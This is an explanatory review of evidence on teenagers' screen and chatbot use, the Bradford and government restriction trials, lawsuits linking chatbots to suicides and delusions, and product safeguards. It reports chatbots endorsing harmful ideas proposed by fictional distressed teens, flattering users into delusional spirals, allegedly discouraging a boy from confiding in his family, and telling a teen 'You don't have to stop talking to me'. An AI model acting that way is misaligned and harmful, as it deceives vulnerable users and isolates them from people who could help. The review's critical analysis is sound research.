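Randomised trials could settle much of this, but relatively few have included anyone under 18, according to *Effects of reducing screen media use on mental health, sleep, physical activity*. The paper describes a planned trial that will randomise whole groups of friends, because a teenager who gives up Snapchat alone for a month has a very different experience from one whose friends give it up too.

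Results from young adults, who are slightly older, look encouraging. *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health* (Calvert, Cipriani and colleagues, 2025) reported that a one-week break from social media reduced depressive symptoms by 24.8% and anxiety by 16.1%. But this was a cohort study, not a randomised trial, so some of the improvement may reflect who chose to take part or what they expected to happen.

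In May 2026 the British government tested restrictions on teenagers. For DSIT's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026), the research firm Savanta interviewed 309 young people aged 13 to 17 and their parents before and after a month in which most of the teenagers followed one of three restrictions.

| Rule | What families reported |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes a day on each app | More deliberate use, but the lowest compliance and many arguments |
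| No social media from 9pm to 7am | The most consistent improvement in sleep; little change in daytime use |
| Removal of the apps | Better concentration and more family time, but the greatest loss of contact with friends |

Many participants felt calmer after an irritable first week, but several also felt cut off from their friends, who were still making weekend plans in group chats. DSIT allocated families to groups by preference, some families later switched to a different rule, and the outcomes were mostly self-reported. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to new policies announced on social media curfews* that the report "should be read as a feasibility study". That is fair, and the report makes no claim about cause.

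Schools can also teach pupils to manage their digital media use instead of restricting it. *Digital media balance and mental health* found a small reduction in distress among adolescents who took a school course on balanced use, compared with those who didn't, and some of the benefits lasted a year. The course also taught social and emotional skills, which may have helped pupils regardless of how they used their phones.

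A much stronger test began in Bradford in September 2026. Orben, whose survey analyses sceptics often cite, runs it with Dan Lewer of the Born in Bradford research programme, according to the University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study*. ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* (2026), the public registration, sets out the plan:

1. Recruit about 4,500 pupils aged 12 to 15 at ten to twelve secondary schools.
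2. Randomly assign whole year groups, so that every school has at least one restricted year and one unrestricted year.
3. Have everyone install the same app. In the restricted years, it allows one hour of social media a day in total and none between 9pm and 7am. In the others, it only records use.
4. After six weeks, compare the pupils' anxiety, and also their depression and well-being.

Restricting a whole year group addresses the main complaint of the teenagers in the government pilot, since most of a pupil's school friends will be under the same limit. It also makes the trial less precise, because pupils in a year group resemble one another and each adds less information than a pupil recruited separately. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of pupils in a group and ρ is the share of the variation in anxiety that lies between groups.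 With 33 groups of about 136 pupils and an assumed ρ of 0.01, the 4,500 pupils provide as much information as about 1,900 recruited separately. The smallest difference the trial has an 80% chance of detecting rises from 0.08 SD to about 0.13 SD, before any gain from adjusting for how anxious pupils were at the start. The trial should still be able to detect a benefit like the 0.17 SD that Burnell and colleagues found, mostly in adults.

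Using the Bradford survey, Pickavance and colleagues estimated that a one-hour cap would reduce the share of pupils with clinical levels of anxiety and depression from 10.7% to about 8.5% if the link between social media and symptoms were entirely causal. That assumption is very uncertain, and six weeks may be too short for the full benefit to appear. Pupils will also know which version of the app they have, and some will use social media on a laptop instead. Lightfoot and Lewer (2026), in *Adolescent perspectives on potential social media restrictions for under 16s*, expect results in spring or summer 2027.

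### What teenagers use chatbots for

In the autumn of 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 64% of American 13- to 17-year-olds had used a chatbot and 28% did so daily. Practical uses were the most common. In Pew's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), 57% had used chatbots to search for information and 54% for schoolwork, compared with 16% for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

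Adults are not very different from adolescents. In Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), 10% of adults said they used chatbots for emotional support and 4% for companionship. Among adults under 30, about one in five said they got emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). By this measure, young adults, not minors, are the most exposed, though the adult survey came a few months later, while use was growing.

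These percentages are far below the 70% of American teenagers who use AI companions according to some reports cited by Kirk and colleagues. Estimates depend heavily on what counts as companion use. A survey could count a teenager who once joked with a cartoon character on Character.AI but never asked a chatbot for comfort. Of the teenagers Pew surveyed, 47% had used chatbots for fun.

Phone records suggest that teenagers' use of chatbots is typically light, though a few use them heavily. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbots and teens’ mental health*, describes a study of 6,488 children whose families had installed a monitoring app. Over eight months, half of the 15- to 17-year-olds opened a generative AI app. The median user spent less than a minute a day on these apps, and the heaviest users spent more than 40 minutes. Families who monitor their children's phones are not typical, and five of the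 study's eight authors worked for the company that makes the monitoring app.

The best figures on mental health come from *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 conducted in November 2025. It found that 19.2%, equivalent to about 8.2 million young people, had ever sought a chatbot's advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The same team had found 13.1% in February and March that year, using a slightly differently worded question. In the unweighted data, the share rose with age, from about 10% at 12 to 14 to 19% at 15 to 17 and 25% at 18 to 21.

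Of those who had asked a chatbot for such advice, 63.3% had told no one. About 28% had told a friend, and only 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor. These percentages are based on about 184 people, so the margin of error on the 63.3% is at least 7 points either way. It is also unclear how unusual this secrecy is, since many teenagers have always kept their worries from their parents. Still, a friend who hears something alarming can tell an adult, but no one is in a position to notice if a chatbot gives bad advice to someone who has told nobody.

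Some young people use chatbots in addition to professional help. Of those who had talked to a doctor about their mental health in the previous six months, 27.7% had asked a chatbot, compared with 19.2% of the whole sample. But only 21.1% of the sample had talked to a doctor, so about 70% of the chatbot users had not done so in that period (1 − 0.211 × 0.277 / 0.192 ≈ 0.70).

### Tests with invented teenagers

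Moen describes a 2025 experiment in which a researcher at Boston University's medical school posed as three fictional adolescents in distress to ten chatbots, including therapy bots, companions and general-purpose assistants. Each adolescent proposed two bad ideas, which included quitting school, getting involved with an older teacher and spending a month away from all other people. The chatbots endorsed 19 of the 60 proposals (32%), and none of them opposed all six it was given.

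The idea of avoiding all human contact is an especially relevant test because a chatbot that agrees with it is directly encouraging isolation. Such agreement also looks like the sycophancy that Cheng and colleagues measured using adults' quarrels, except that an adolescent has less experience with which to judge the chatbot's response.

The experiment is too small to rank products. Each of the ten chatbots faced only six proposals, and four chatbots endorsed at least half of them. If all ten had had the same 32% chance of endorsing any proposal, which was the average, about three would have reached half by luck alone. That average also covers products with very different purposes, and a failure is arguably worse in a product that presents itself as a therapist. No humans answered the same messages, so we don't know how often a teenager's best friend would have endorsed the proposals.

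### What teenagers say they gain

In the survey by McBain and colleagues, a quarter of the young people who had sought advice called it very helpful, and another two-thirds called it somewhat helpful. The researchers warn that these ratings may reflect flattery rather than good advice. Experiments with adults support the warning, since participants gave higher ratings to models that wrongly took their side. Still, it would be odd to dismiss everything teenagers say about their own lives. "Somewhat helpful" is a modest claim, and a chatbot that suggests a walk or helps someone word an apology could well deserve that rating.

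The benefits may be greatest for those with little other help. About four in ten American teenagers who had a major depressive episode in the past year received no mental health care. Among the survey's chatbot users, Black respondents were much more likely than white ones to ask for advice at least monthly, but only 16 of the users were Black, so the estimate is very imprecise. McBain and colleagues suggest that Black respondents may have less access to professionals or find them less responsive.

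Social media offers a parallel. The National Academies committee thought that online communities can be valuable to teenagers who lack support offline, including those who are seriously ill or bereaved. But that support comes from other people in the same situation. A teenager may be able to tell a chatbot something they dare not say at home, but the chatbot can't introduce them to others with the same experience.

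The American Psychological Association accepted in a June 2025 advisory, which Moen summarises, that AI may offer companionship to young people who struggle to form relationships. It also warned that adolescents may find it hard to tell simulated empathy from real understanding, and that relationships with AI could displace those with people. It recommended protective default settings for young users, regular reminders that they are talking to a machine, less design aimed at maximising engagement, and a link to a crisis line when a user mentions suicide. These are precautions, and the association said the research was still developing.

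### How far the adult evidence applies

Almost none of the causal evidence on chatbots comes from minors. Participants in the month-long trials and the Stanford experiment in giving up AI were adults, and those in the trial with the chatbot Sam were university students. Surveys such as Pew's describe what teenagers do at one point in time, so they can't show whether a 14-year-old who confides in a chatbot this year will have fewer friends next year.

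Such trials are hard to run ethically. Few ethics committees would be comfortable letting researchers assign 14-year-olds to an AI companion when chatbots have endorsed a third of the harmful ideas proposed to them. Researchers would also normally need a parent's consent, and most of the young people who ask chatbots for advice have told no adult. The teenagers who are most private about their use would probably not take part, because they would have to reveal it to a parent.

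Asking existing users to stop is easier to defend, and the Bradford trial shows that an ethics committee will approve restrictions for 12-year-olds. But taking a chatbot away from a distressed teenager who has no one else to talk to is also risky. A safer design might let teenagers keep using their current chatbots and randomise one feature, such as how readily the chatbot agrees with them.

Until someone runs trials like these, the adult results that depend mainly on the software are the safest to apply to teenagers. A model that flatters adults will presumably flatter a 15-year-old, unless the company has changed it for minors. The effect on the 15-year-old could well be larger, because flattery worked better on adults who thought their adviser was objective, and the psychologists worry that adolescents will credit a chatbot with understanding it doesn't have. The brief relief from loneliness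 probably occurs in teenagers too, since it appeared in ordinary adults after 15 minutes with a warm chatbot.

Findings about friendship are harder to apply to adolescents. The trial with Sam may be the closest guide, because school pupils, like new students, are surrounded by potential friends, and in that trial only texting a fellow student reduced loneliness. But pupils see their classmates five days a week whether or not they use AI, so they may have less contact to lose than the adults who gave up ChatGPT. Teenagers are also still learning how to start a friendship and repair one after a quarrel. If they get less practice because they use a chatbot, the effect might not show up on a loneliness questionnaire for years.

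## What do the suicides and delusions linked to chatbots show?

None of the month-long trials could have detected an effect of chatbots on suicide or psychosis, because such crises are too rare among a few thousand volunteers. The evidence comes mainly from lawsuits, which describe a few lives closely, and from counts of worrying conversations, which cover millions of people but reveal little about any of them. Suicide usually has several causes, and neither kind of evidence separates them easily. (In the United States, anyone thinking about suicide can call or text 988 at any hour, and many other countries have similar lines.)

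### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in a federal court in Florida over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had died by suicide earlier that year. She alleged that the company lacked proper measures to stop him forming an inappropriate relationship with a chatbot and that this relationship led him to withdraw from his family (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). She also alleged that the platform did not respond adequately when he began to express thoughts of self-harm. According to court documents, he was messaging a chatbot shortly before he died. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (JURIST, 2026) reports that he had been struggling with his mental health. This could have been a reason for his heavy use, a result of it,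 or both.

Character.AI argued that users have a free-speech right to receive what its chatbots write, and that it provides a service, not a product. In 2025 the judge allowed claims including negligence and strict product liability to proceed, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). She accepted that the company could invoke its users' rights but was not prepared to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. At that stage judges assume the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling did not decide whether the chatbot had harmed the boy.

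In January 2026, before any jury had heard the evidence, the defendants agreed to settle this case and four others on terms they did not disclose. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October and is looking for a buyer, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

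### Raine v. OpenAI

The Raine family sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, after their teenage son died by suicide. The Center for Humane Technology, which advised the family's lawyers, summarises the allegations in its *Litigation Case Study*. The family say that he first used ChatGPT for homework and that his use grew sharply over several months. They allege that it discouraged him from confiding in them, mentioned suicide six times as often as he did, and kept asking follow-up questions even as self-harm flags on his account rose tenfold.

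These allegations differ in how much they would prove. The number of times the chatbot mentioned suicide is weak evidence by itself, since a chatbot that repeatedly urges someone to call a suicide helpline will also mention suicide often. Discouraging a boy in danger from talking to his family would be far more serious, because it could cut him off from the people best able to help. The flags bear on what OpenAI could have known, because if the family's account is right, its software detected the danger and the conversations still continued. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the family also say that OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology for conversations about self-harm.

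On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve and wrote that its top priority was "making sure ChatGPT doesn't make a hard moment worse". In court, it calls ChatGPT a "software-based service". If the judge agrees that ChatGPT is a service, the company could avoid strict product liability, which requires a plaintiff to prove that a defect caused harm but not that the company was careless.

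The Raines' case is still undecided. A judge grouped it with eleven other suits, a move that OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re*, 2026). By December 2026 the group had grown to 33 suits, and whether ChatGPT is a product was still in dispute (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). Lawyers had told the court in July to expect 50 or more suits, and the litigation could last for years (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026).

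### Harm to other people

Some later suits are about whether a company is responsible when a user harms someone else. The heirs of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman are suing OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT intensified her son's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her before he killed her and himself (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026 a federal judge allowed a second suit over the same deaths to proceed alongside the first, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

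Other plaintiffs argue that OpenAI should have warned the police. After a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, the families of seven victims sued the company for failing to report the alleged attacker. People who were present filed thirty more complaints in September (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in*). In response to a similar suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI said that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A duty to report users could save lives, but it could also deter people from confiding in a chatbot, including the many young people who have told nobody else.

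### How a delusion might grow

A delusion is a false belief that someone holds firmly despite strong evidence against it. Delusions are common in psychosis, in which a person loses touch with reality, and they can also occur in mania, a state of unusually high energy that often brings grandiose ideas and little need for sleep. Critics say chatbots can feed delusions through a spiral:

1. A user states a belief, such as that strangers are sending them coded messages.
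2. The chatbot affirms the belief or adds details to it.
3. The conversation goes on for hours or resumes on later days, and the chatbot's safeguards weaken.
4. The user sees less of people who would disagree, or stops telling them about the belief.

The plaintiffs' lawyers gave a version of this account in the petition that the San Francisco Superior Court granted. They blamed ChatGPT's memory, humanlike manner, flattery and constant availability. They also said it missed opportunities to help users when they began to doubt their own beliefs. The lawyers had an interest in presenting one design as the common cause of every case, so the steps in the account need independent support.

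The studies of sycophancy already provide good evidence for the second step.

The third step is plausible because a language model bases each reply on the conversation so far. If ten earlier messages treat a belief as true, the model's next reply is based partly on those messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) calls long conversations "a particularly challenging setting" and reports that the company's newest models remained more than 95% reliable in a test of difficult ones. Long conversations would be riskier even if safeguards never weakened. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply would be 10% after ten replies and 87% after 200 (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰).

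Some invented numbers show why the fourth step matters. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that her colleagues are plotting against her, which is odds of 1 to 9. She treats each time the chatbot agrees as evidence that multiplies the odds by 1.5. After it has agreed ten times:

odds = (1/9) × 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 6.4, a probability of about 86%

If the chatbot would have agreed whether or not the belief was true, its agreement is no evidence, and she should still put the probability at 10%. Suppose she also talks to a friend, whose doubts halve the odds on five occasions. The odds fall from 6.4 to 6.4/32 = 0.2, so with the same flattery she ends up at about 17% instead of about 86%.

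This arithmetic applies better to someone who is gradually misled than to someone with a psychotic illness, who may dismiss the friend's doubts or decide that the friend is part of the plot. There is also little direct evidence for the fourth step. The trials that linked AI use to less human contact found small effects in ordinary adults and did not study delusions.

### What individual cases can establish

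A complete transcript can show whether the user or the chatbot first raised an idea, how the chatbot responded to signs of danger, and whether it encouraged the user to contact someone. In the suit described by The San Francisco Focal, a Lebanese family allege that ChatGPT introduced their 15-year-old son to dark existential ideas without being asked. This differs from affirming a belief that a user already holds. The chat records could confirm or refute the allegation, but they could not show how the son would have felt if he had never used ChatGPT.

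Lawsuits also give a poor sample of users, because families sue after a disaster and lawyers choose which cases to take. The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed Garcia's suit and also represent the plaintiffs who asked the California court to group the ChatGPT cases. The complaints may resemble one another partly because the same lawyers wrote them.

Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations largely avoids this problem, because nobody selected the conversations for ending badly. But some of the users who seemed to have acted on a false belief may have had unfounded faith in a business plan, for example, rather than a delusion. The researchers could not examine the users or follow them after the chat. The two kinds of evidence would be more useful together. Clinicians could ask every patient admitted to a group of hospitals with a first episode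 of psychosis for permission to read their chats, then check whether the symptoms or the heavy chatbot use began first.

### OpenAI's weekly estimates

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis in a given week. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, according to the Australian Psychological Society, so 0.01% of them is about 80,000 people.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
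|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Adding the rows would overstate the total because some people are in more than one. Multiplying the weekly figures by 52 would not give a yearly figure, because the same person may show signs in many weeks. If the shares had stayed the same until ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in August 2026, the weekly figures would have been 700,000, 1.5 million and 1.5 million. But OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods and its users' behaviour changed.

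The company also said that it had to accept some false alarms in order to detect a useful share of real cases. As with the severe cases in the Claude study, these errors could make up much of the total. Suppose that 400,000 of the 800 million users, or 0.05%, really had signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that found 80% of them and wrongly flagged just 0.03% of everyone else would produce:

- **Correctly flagged:** 320,000 people
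- **Wrongly flagged:** about 240,000 people
- **Missed:** 80,000 people

That also gives 560,000 flagged users, but more than four in ten would be false alarms. Any rule that required companies to report flagged users to the police would have the same problem.

### Why the counts don't show causation

OpenAI's counts show that a great many people talk to ChatGPT about a crisis, so how it replies matters. The counts don't show how many of these people would have been well without ChatGPT, because their distress may have led them to use it.

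Comparing the counts with background rates is difficult, partly because the weekly rate depends on how long suicidal planning lasts. Suppose that 1% of adults plan suicide at some point in a year. If each such period lasts two weeks, about 0.06% of adults will be in one during some part of any given week (1% × 3/52). If it lasts six weeks, the figure is about 0.13%, close to OpenAI's 0.15%. A fair comparison would need weekly rates for people of the same ages in the same countries, based on the same signs, and an estimate of how many people in crisis tell a chatbot. Even if ChatGPT's figure matched the background rate, the chatbot could be harming some users and helping others.

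Suicides raise the same problem. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. Among a billion chatbot users, that would be 100,000 deaths a year even if chatbots had no effect, and some of those people would have discussed their suicidal thoughts with a chatbot. Dozens of lawsuits are therefore compatible with serious harm, no overall effect, or even a benefit. If chatbots raised the suicide rate by 1%, a thousand more users would die each year, but national statistics would probably not reveal the increase.

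A better comparison would use changes in the chatbot that users did not choose. When a company replaces a model, it can check whether signs of crisis rise or fall among people who were already using the product. Better still, it could randomly assign users to one of two versions that both meet its safety standards. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning in a week, an 80% chance of detecting a one-tenth change in that share requires about

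2 × 2.8² × 0.0015 × 0.9985 / 0.00015² ≈ 1 million people per version.

That is a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. The company would still have to interpret the result carefully, because a more sympathetic model might lead people to disclose more without making them more distressed. Linking the trial to medical records, with users' consent, would help distinguish an increase in disclosure from an increase in harm.

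### Causing a crisis, worsening one and failing to help

Plaintiffs make different claims about what chatbots did. In one lawsuit described in McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), the family of a 23-year-old man allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after an upgrade to GPT-4o. Evidence for such a claim would include new illness in people with no earlier signs of it, and higher rates of illness among users than among similar people without access to the same model. One person's history can make the claim more or less believable, but psychosis and depression often begin in young adulthood even without chatbot use.

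Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports a more limited claim. A man with bipolar disorder says that ChatGPT drove him deeper into delusions he already had and encouraged him to attempt suicide. His earlier illness does not refute this claim, because he is alleging that the chatbot made the illness worse. Useful evidence would include medical records from before and after the conversations, the timing of any change in treatment, and transcripts in which the delusions grow after the chatbot endorses them. Even this evidence might not settle the cause, because mania can worsen on its own while also making someone talk to a chatbot all night.

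Some parents instead allege that a chatbot did too little to prevent a death, as in a case reported by Washenko (2026) in *Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI*. Supporting that claim requires comparing what the chatbot wrote with what it should have written, and giving some reason to think a better reply would have changed what happened. What a chatbot should have written is not always clear, since clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. Showing that a better reply would have changed what happened is even harder, because people sometimes ignore good advice from therapists too.

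American law generally does not require strangers to rescue one another, so plaintiffs present missing safeguards as a defect in a product that the company designed and sold. But a lawyer may struggle to trace a dangerous reply to a particular design decision. National Law Review raises this difficulty by quoting Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote that nobody knows precisely why a model chooses one word over another. Experts could still test the design by giving several versions of the model the same conversation up to the dangerous point and counting how often each one responds badly. This experiment would not show how the user would have reacted to a different answer.

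A civil court decides whether it is more likely than not that a defendant's conduct contributed to harm in one case, while scientists usually estimate how much a product changes the rate of harm across many people. California courts usually ask whether the conduct was a "substantial factor", which leaves room for other causes. If using a product multiplies the rate of harm by R, and never prevents a case that would otherwise have occurred, then (R − 1)/R of users' cases would not have happened without it. A 20% increase in suicides (R = 1.2) would be a public health emergency, yet it would account for only one in six suicides among users. That statistic alone would not prove a family's case, but a transcript and medical records might. A jury could therefore reasonably find that a chatbot contributed to one person's death while scientists remained unsure whether chatbots raise or lower the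 number of suicides.

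## Which product changes reduce the harm?

Companies can change what a feed ranks for, how long a product keeps people engaged, how a chatbot behaves and who may use it. Most outside tests check whether a safeguard works as advertised, which is easier to find out than whether it makes people less lonely or harder to manipulate.

### Ranking by what people say they want

A platform can ask a sample of users whether a post was worth seeing, train a model to predict how other users would answer, and add that prediction to the ranking formula. If the prediction has enough weight, posts that people reply to angrily but aren't glad to have seen will rank lower. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed based on Twitter users' own ratings and found that it was less angry, though attacks on the reader's opponents stayed about as common.

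People seem to know their own tastes. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) studied members of MovieLens, a film recommendation site. A member's guess about how they would rate a film predicted their later rating better than all the recommender's signals combined, and adding the guess to those signals cut the forecasting error by a quarter. But members left most of the prompts unanswered, and summaries of their earlier guesses could not replace a fresh one. Someone choosing a film for the evening might answer one question, but people won't answer one before each of several hundred short videos.

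Surveys sent afterwards have the same problem. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes POPROX, a research news service that sent readers a short weekly survey and got very few responses. If satisfied readers are more likely to reply, the model will mostly learn what satisfied readers like.

It is also unclear whether a platform should follow what people say they want or what they click on when the two differ. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) had young adults scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and also divide a fixed number of coins among kinds of content. Participants showed a gap between stated and revealed preferences if they gave low-quality news one coin or none and then engaged with it. Dividing coins forces people to make trade-offs, which a plain question about their interests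 does not. Even so, someone may give coins to foreign news because they would like to be the kind of person who reads it.

A platform can also demote one kind of post without asking users anything, as Piccardi's team did with hostile political posts on X, but someone has to choose what to demote.

### Infinite scroll, autoplay and time limits

Removing infinite scroll or autoplay gives people a moment to decide whether to continue. In the Kleinberg model, this lowers p, the chance that a user moves on to the next item without thinking. If it lowered p from 0.75 to 0.5 in the earlier example, the user would see three items instead of five and get three times the benefit.

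It is doubtful that one extra tap would do that much. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a Chinese short-video platform where a finished video replays until the user swipes. Users have to swipe for every new video, and they still average about 1.8 hours a day. A stopping point, such as a page that ends, might work better than a gesture people can make without noticing.

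Time limits don't require users to stop and think, but users can switch to other apps. Adults who quit Facebook in the 2020 experiment moved most of that time to other apps, so a limit on one app may do little. A combined limit on all social media, like the one in the Bradford school trial, prevents users from moving their time to another social media app. Families in the British government's pilot also struggled most with the per-app limit.

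*Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to sweeping changes to how minors can use Instagram and Facebook. Meta could find out which changes help by introducing each one to randomly chosen teenagers a few months before the rest get it.

### A sleep campaign that increased late-night use

Luo and colleagues' experiment shows how a well-meant change to a feed can backfire. In spring 2022 the platform, which has over 400 million daily users, had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a randomly chosen 10% of users, it raised the ranking score of these videos:

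score = f(user, video, context) + b

Here f is the ordinary score and b is a small bonus that applied only between 1 and 5 a.m., and only until the user received one reminder. The researchers compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 from the rest.

| Outcome | During the campaign week | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Use between 1 and 5 a.m. | 14.75% higher | Still 3.6% higher in the eighth week |
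| Total use | 2.18% higher | About 0.8–1.0% higher for six weeks |
| Games as a share of recommendations | 3.9% higher | 3.9% higher |
| Books as a share of recommendations | 2.4% lower | 2.4% lower |

These averages include many people who never saw a reminder, since only 18.5% of the first group and 2.3% of the other received one. The researchers estimate that late-night use rose by 93% among people who saw a reminder because of the bonus. That percentage is relative to the average for all users, about a third of whom never opened the app at those hours. The rise was presumably smaller relative to these people's own usual late-night use.

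Luo and colleagues explain the result as a feedback loop:

1. The recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos, so it seldom showed them any.
2. Because it seldom showed them, it gathered little evidence of its mistake.
3. The bonus put a celebrity in the feed, and people watched.
4. The system treated these reactions as new data and revised its estimate of what those users liked.
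5. When the campaign ended, b went back to zero, but f had changed. The feed kept recommending more of the entertainment that celebrity fans tend to watch.

The lasting shift in recommendations fits this account, as does the lack of any effect among people who never used the app at night. But the reminders may instead have acted as advertisements that revived users' interest in celebrities, and the recommendations may have changed in response. A cleaner test would keep the campaign week's data out of training for a random half of the people who got the bonus. If people in the other half kept staying up late and those in this half did not, the recommender's learning would be the cause.

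The researchers describe the episode partly as a correction, because the system learned what people wanted to watch. They may be right, but the experiment measured use, and more viewing at 3 a.m. is weak evidence that people were glad they watched. A platform running such a campaign could exclude responses to it from training, and should keep measuring for months after it ends.

### Less flattery and less friendship

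The most direct way to reduce sycophancy is to change what training rewards. A company can give less weight to users' thumbs-up ratings, reward accurate replies that disappoint the user, and hold back any model that fails a test for flattery. One such test is to describe the same quarrel to the model twice, once from each person's side. A model that tells both people they were right is flattering at least one of them. Counting how often a model disagrees with users would be a worse test, since a model could pass by contradicting people who are correct.

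Companies also need to check which conversations their user ratings come from. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports an outside test of the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched that August for 13- to 17-year-olds. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, an American advocacy group. One tester posed as a teenager who had not slept for four days and was hearing voices. During the conversation, ChatGPT offered two responses and asked which the user preferred. Someone losing touch with reality may well prefer the response that agrees with them.

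Making a chatbot less warm is another option, but in Kirk's trial attachment peaked at moderate warmth, so making a very warm model slightly less warm might increase attachment. In the same trial, discussing emotional topics instead of politics raised people's reliance on the AI by 8.6 points out of 100, while using a warm model instead of a cold one raised it by only 2.7. A reserved chatbot could therefore still make people dependent if they consult it about every worry.

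OpenAI's rules for teenagers forbid ChatGPT to use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. The institute sent 168 prompts about relationships and growing up from accounts registered to a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, before and after the launch. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role play both times, and most of its other answers hardly changed. It named deep blue as its favourite colour, and it replied "You don't have to stop talking to me" when a tester wrote that friends thought they talked to it too much.

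The institute also objects to phrases such as "I understand" and "I'm glad you told me". These seem less serious than the reply about the friends, which undercuts people who are trying to help. The phrases are ordinary courtesies, and a chatbot without them might discourage a frightened teenager from saying more.

Removing habits that prolong a chat can also remove useful ones. Before the launch, nearly every reply to the institute's crisis prompts contained a question, often a safety check such as asking whether the user felt faint. Afterwards, only 13% contained a question. The teenager still received offers to continue the conversation, but lost the safety checks.

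### Reminders, breaks and other people

OpenAI says ChatGPT for Teens may remind users to take a break and that they are talking to an AI. Across nearly 2,000 prompts, the institute's testers saw two break reminders, both in chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions of almost 400 prompts spread over several chats. The software apparently measures the length of a chat, not the time a person has spent, so opening a new chat restarts the count. A session limit would need to count time across all of a user's chats and make an exception for someone in crisis, who shouldn't lose the conversation halfway through.

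A common objection to the other reminder is that people already know they are talking to an AI, and the evidence mostly supports this for adults. Flattery affected people's judgement just as much when researchers labelled the reply as coming from an AI. For an isolated person, the reminder may only point out that nobody else is there.

But people can know that something is an AI and still misjudge what an AI is. In Kirk's trial, four weeks of conversation shifted people's beliefs about whether AI is conscious, and those with a warmer model saw it more as a friend than a tool. A notice that the chatbot tends to agree too readily, or that it can't check on them the next day, would at least give people new information. Researchers could test whether such a notice changes how much people trust bad advice, compared with the usual one.

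Suggestions to contact other people go further, because they give users something to do. Three psychiatrists judged that 201 prompts needed a crisis response, and the share of ChatGPT's replies to them that encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% before the launch to 94% after it. ChatGPT rarely suggested involving an adult when the possible problem was the teenager's relationship with the chatbot, such as a crush on it or a wish to talk all night. Nobody knows how many real teenagers take the advice. Finding out would require assigning the suggestions at random and asking users some weeks later whom they had talked to.

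### What companies have done for minors

In November 2025 Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended chats with its characters. The ban removes the main source of attachment for the minors it reaches, and the company no longer has to make every such chat safe for them. But the ban depends on identifying minors, and those it shuts out may move to an app with fewer safeguards.

The policy's future also depends on who owns the company. When Character.ai filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, it said in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that the service would stay up during the sale but would close if no suitable buyer appeared. By 30 November, a newly formed company had offered $10 million for the app, its user accounts and the chats, according to Brinsa in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*. The offer required a court order allowing the company to transfer the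 chats without asking users for permission again.

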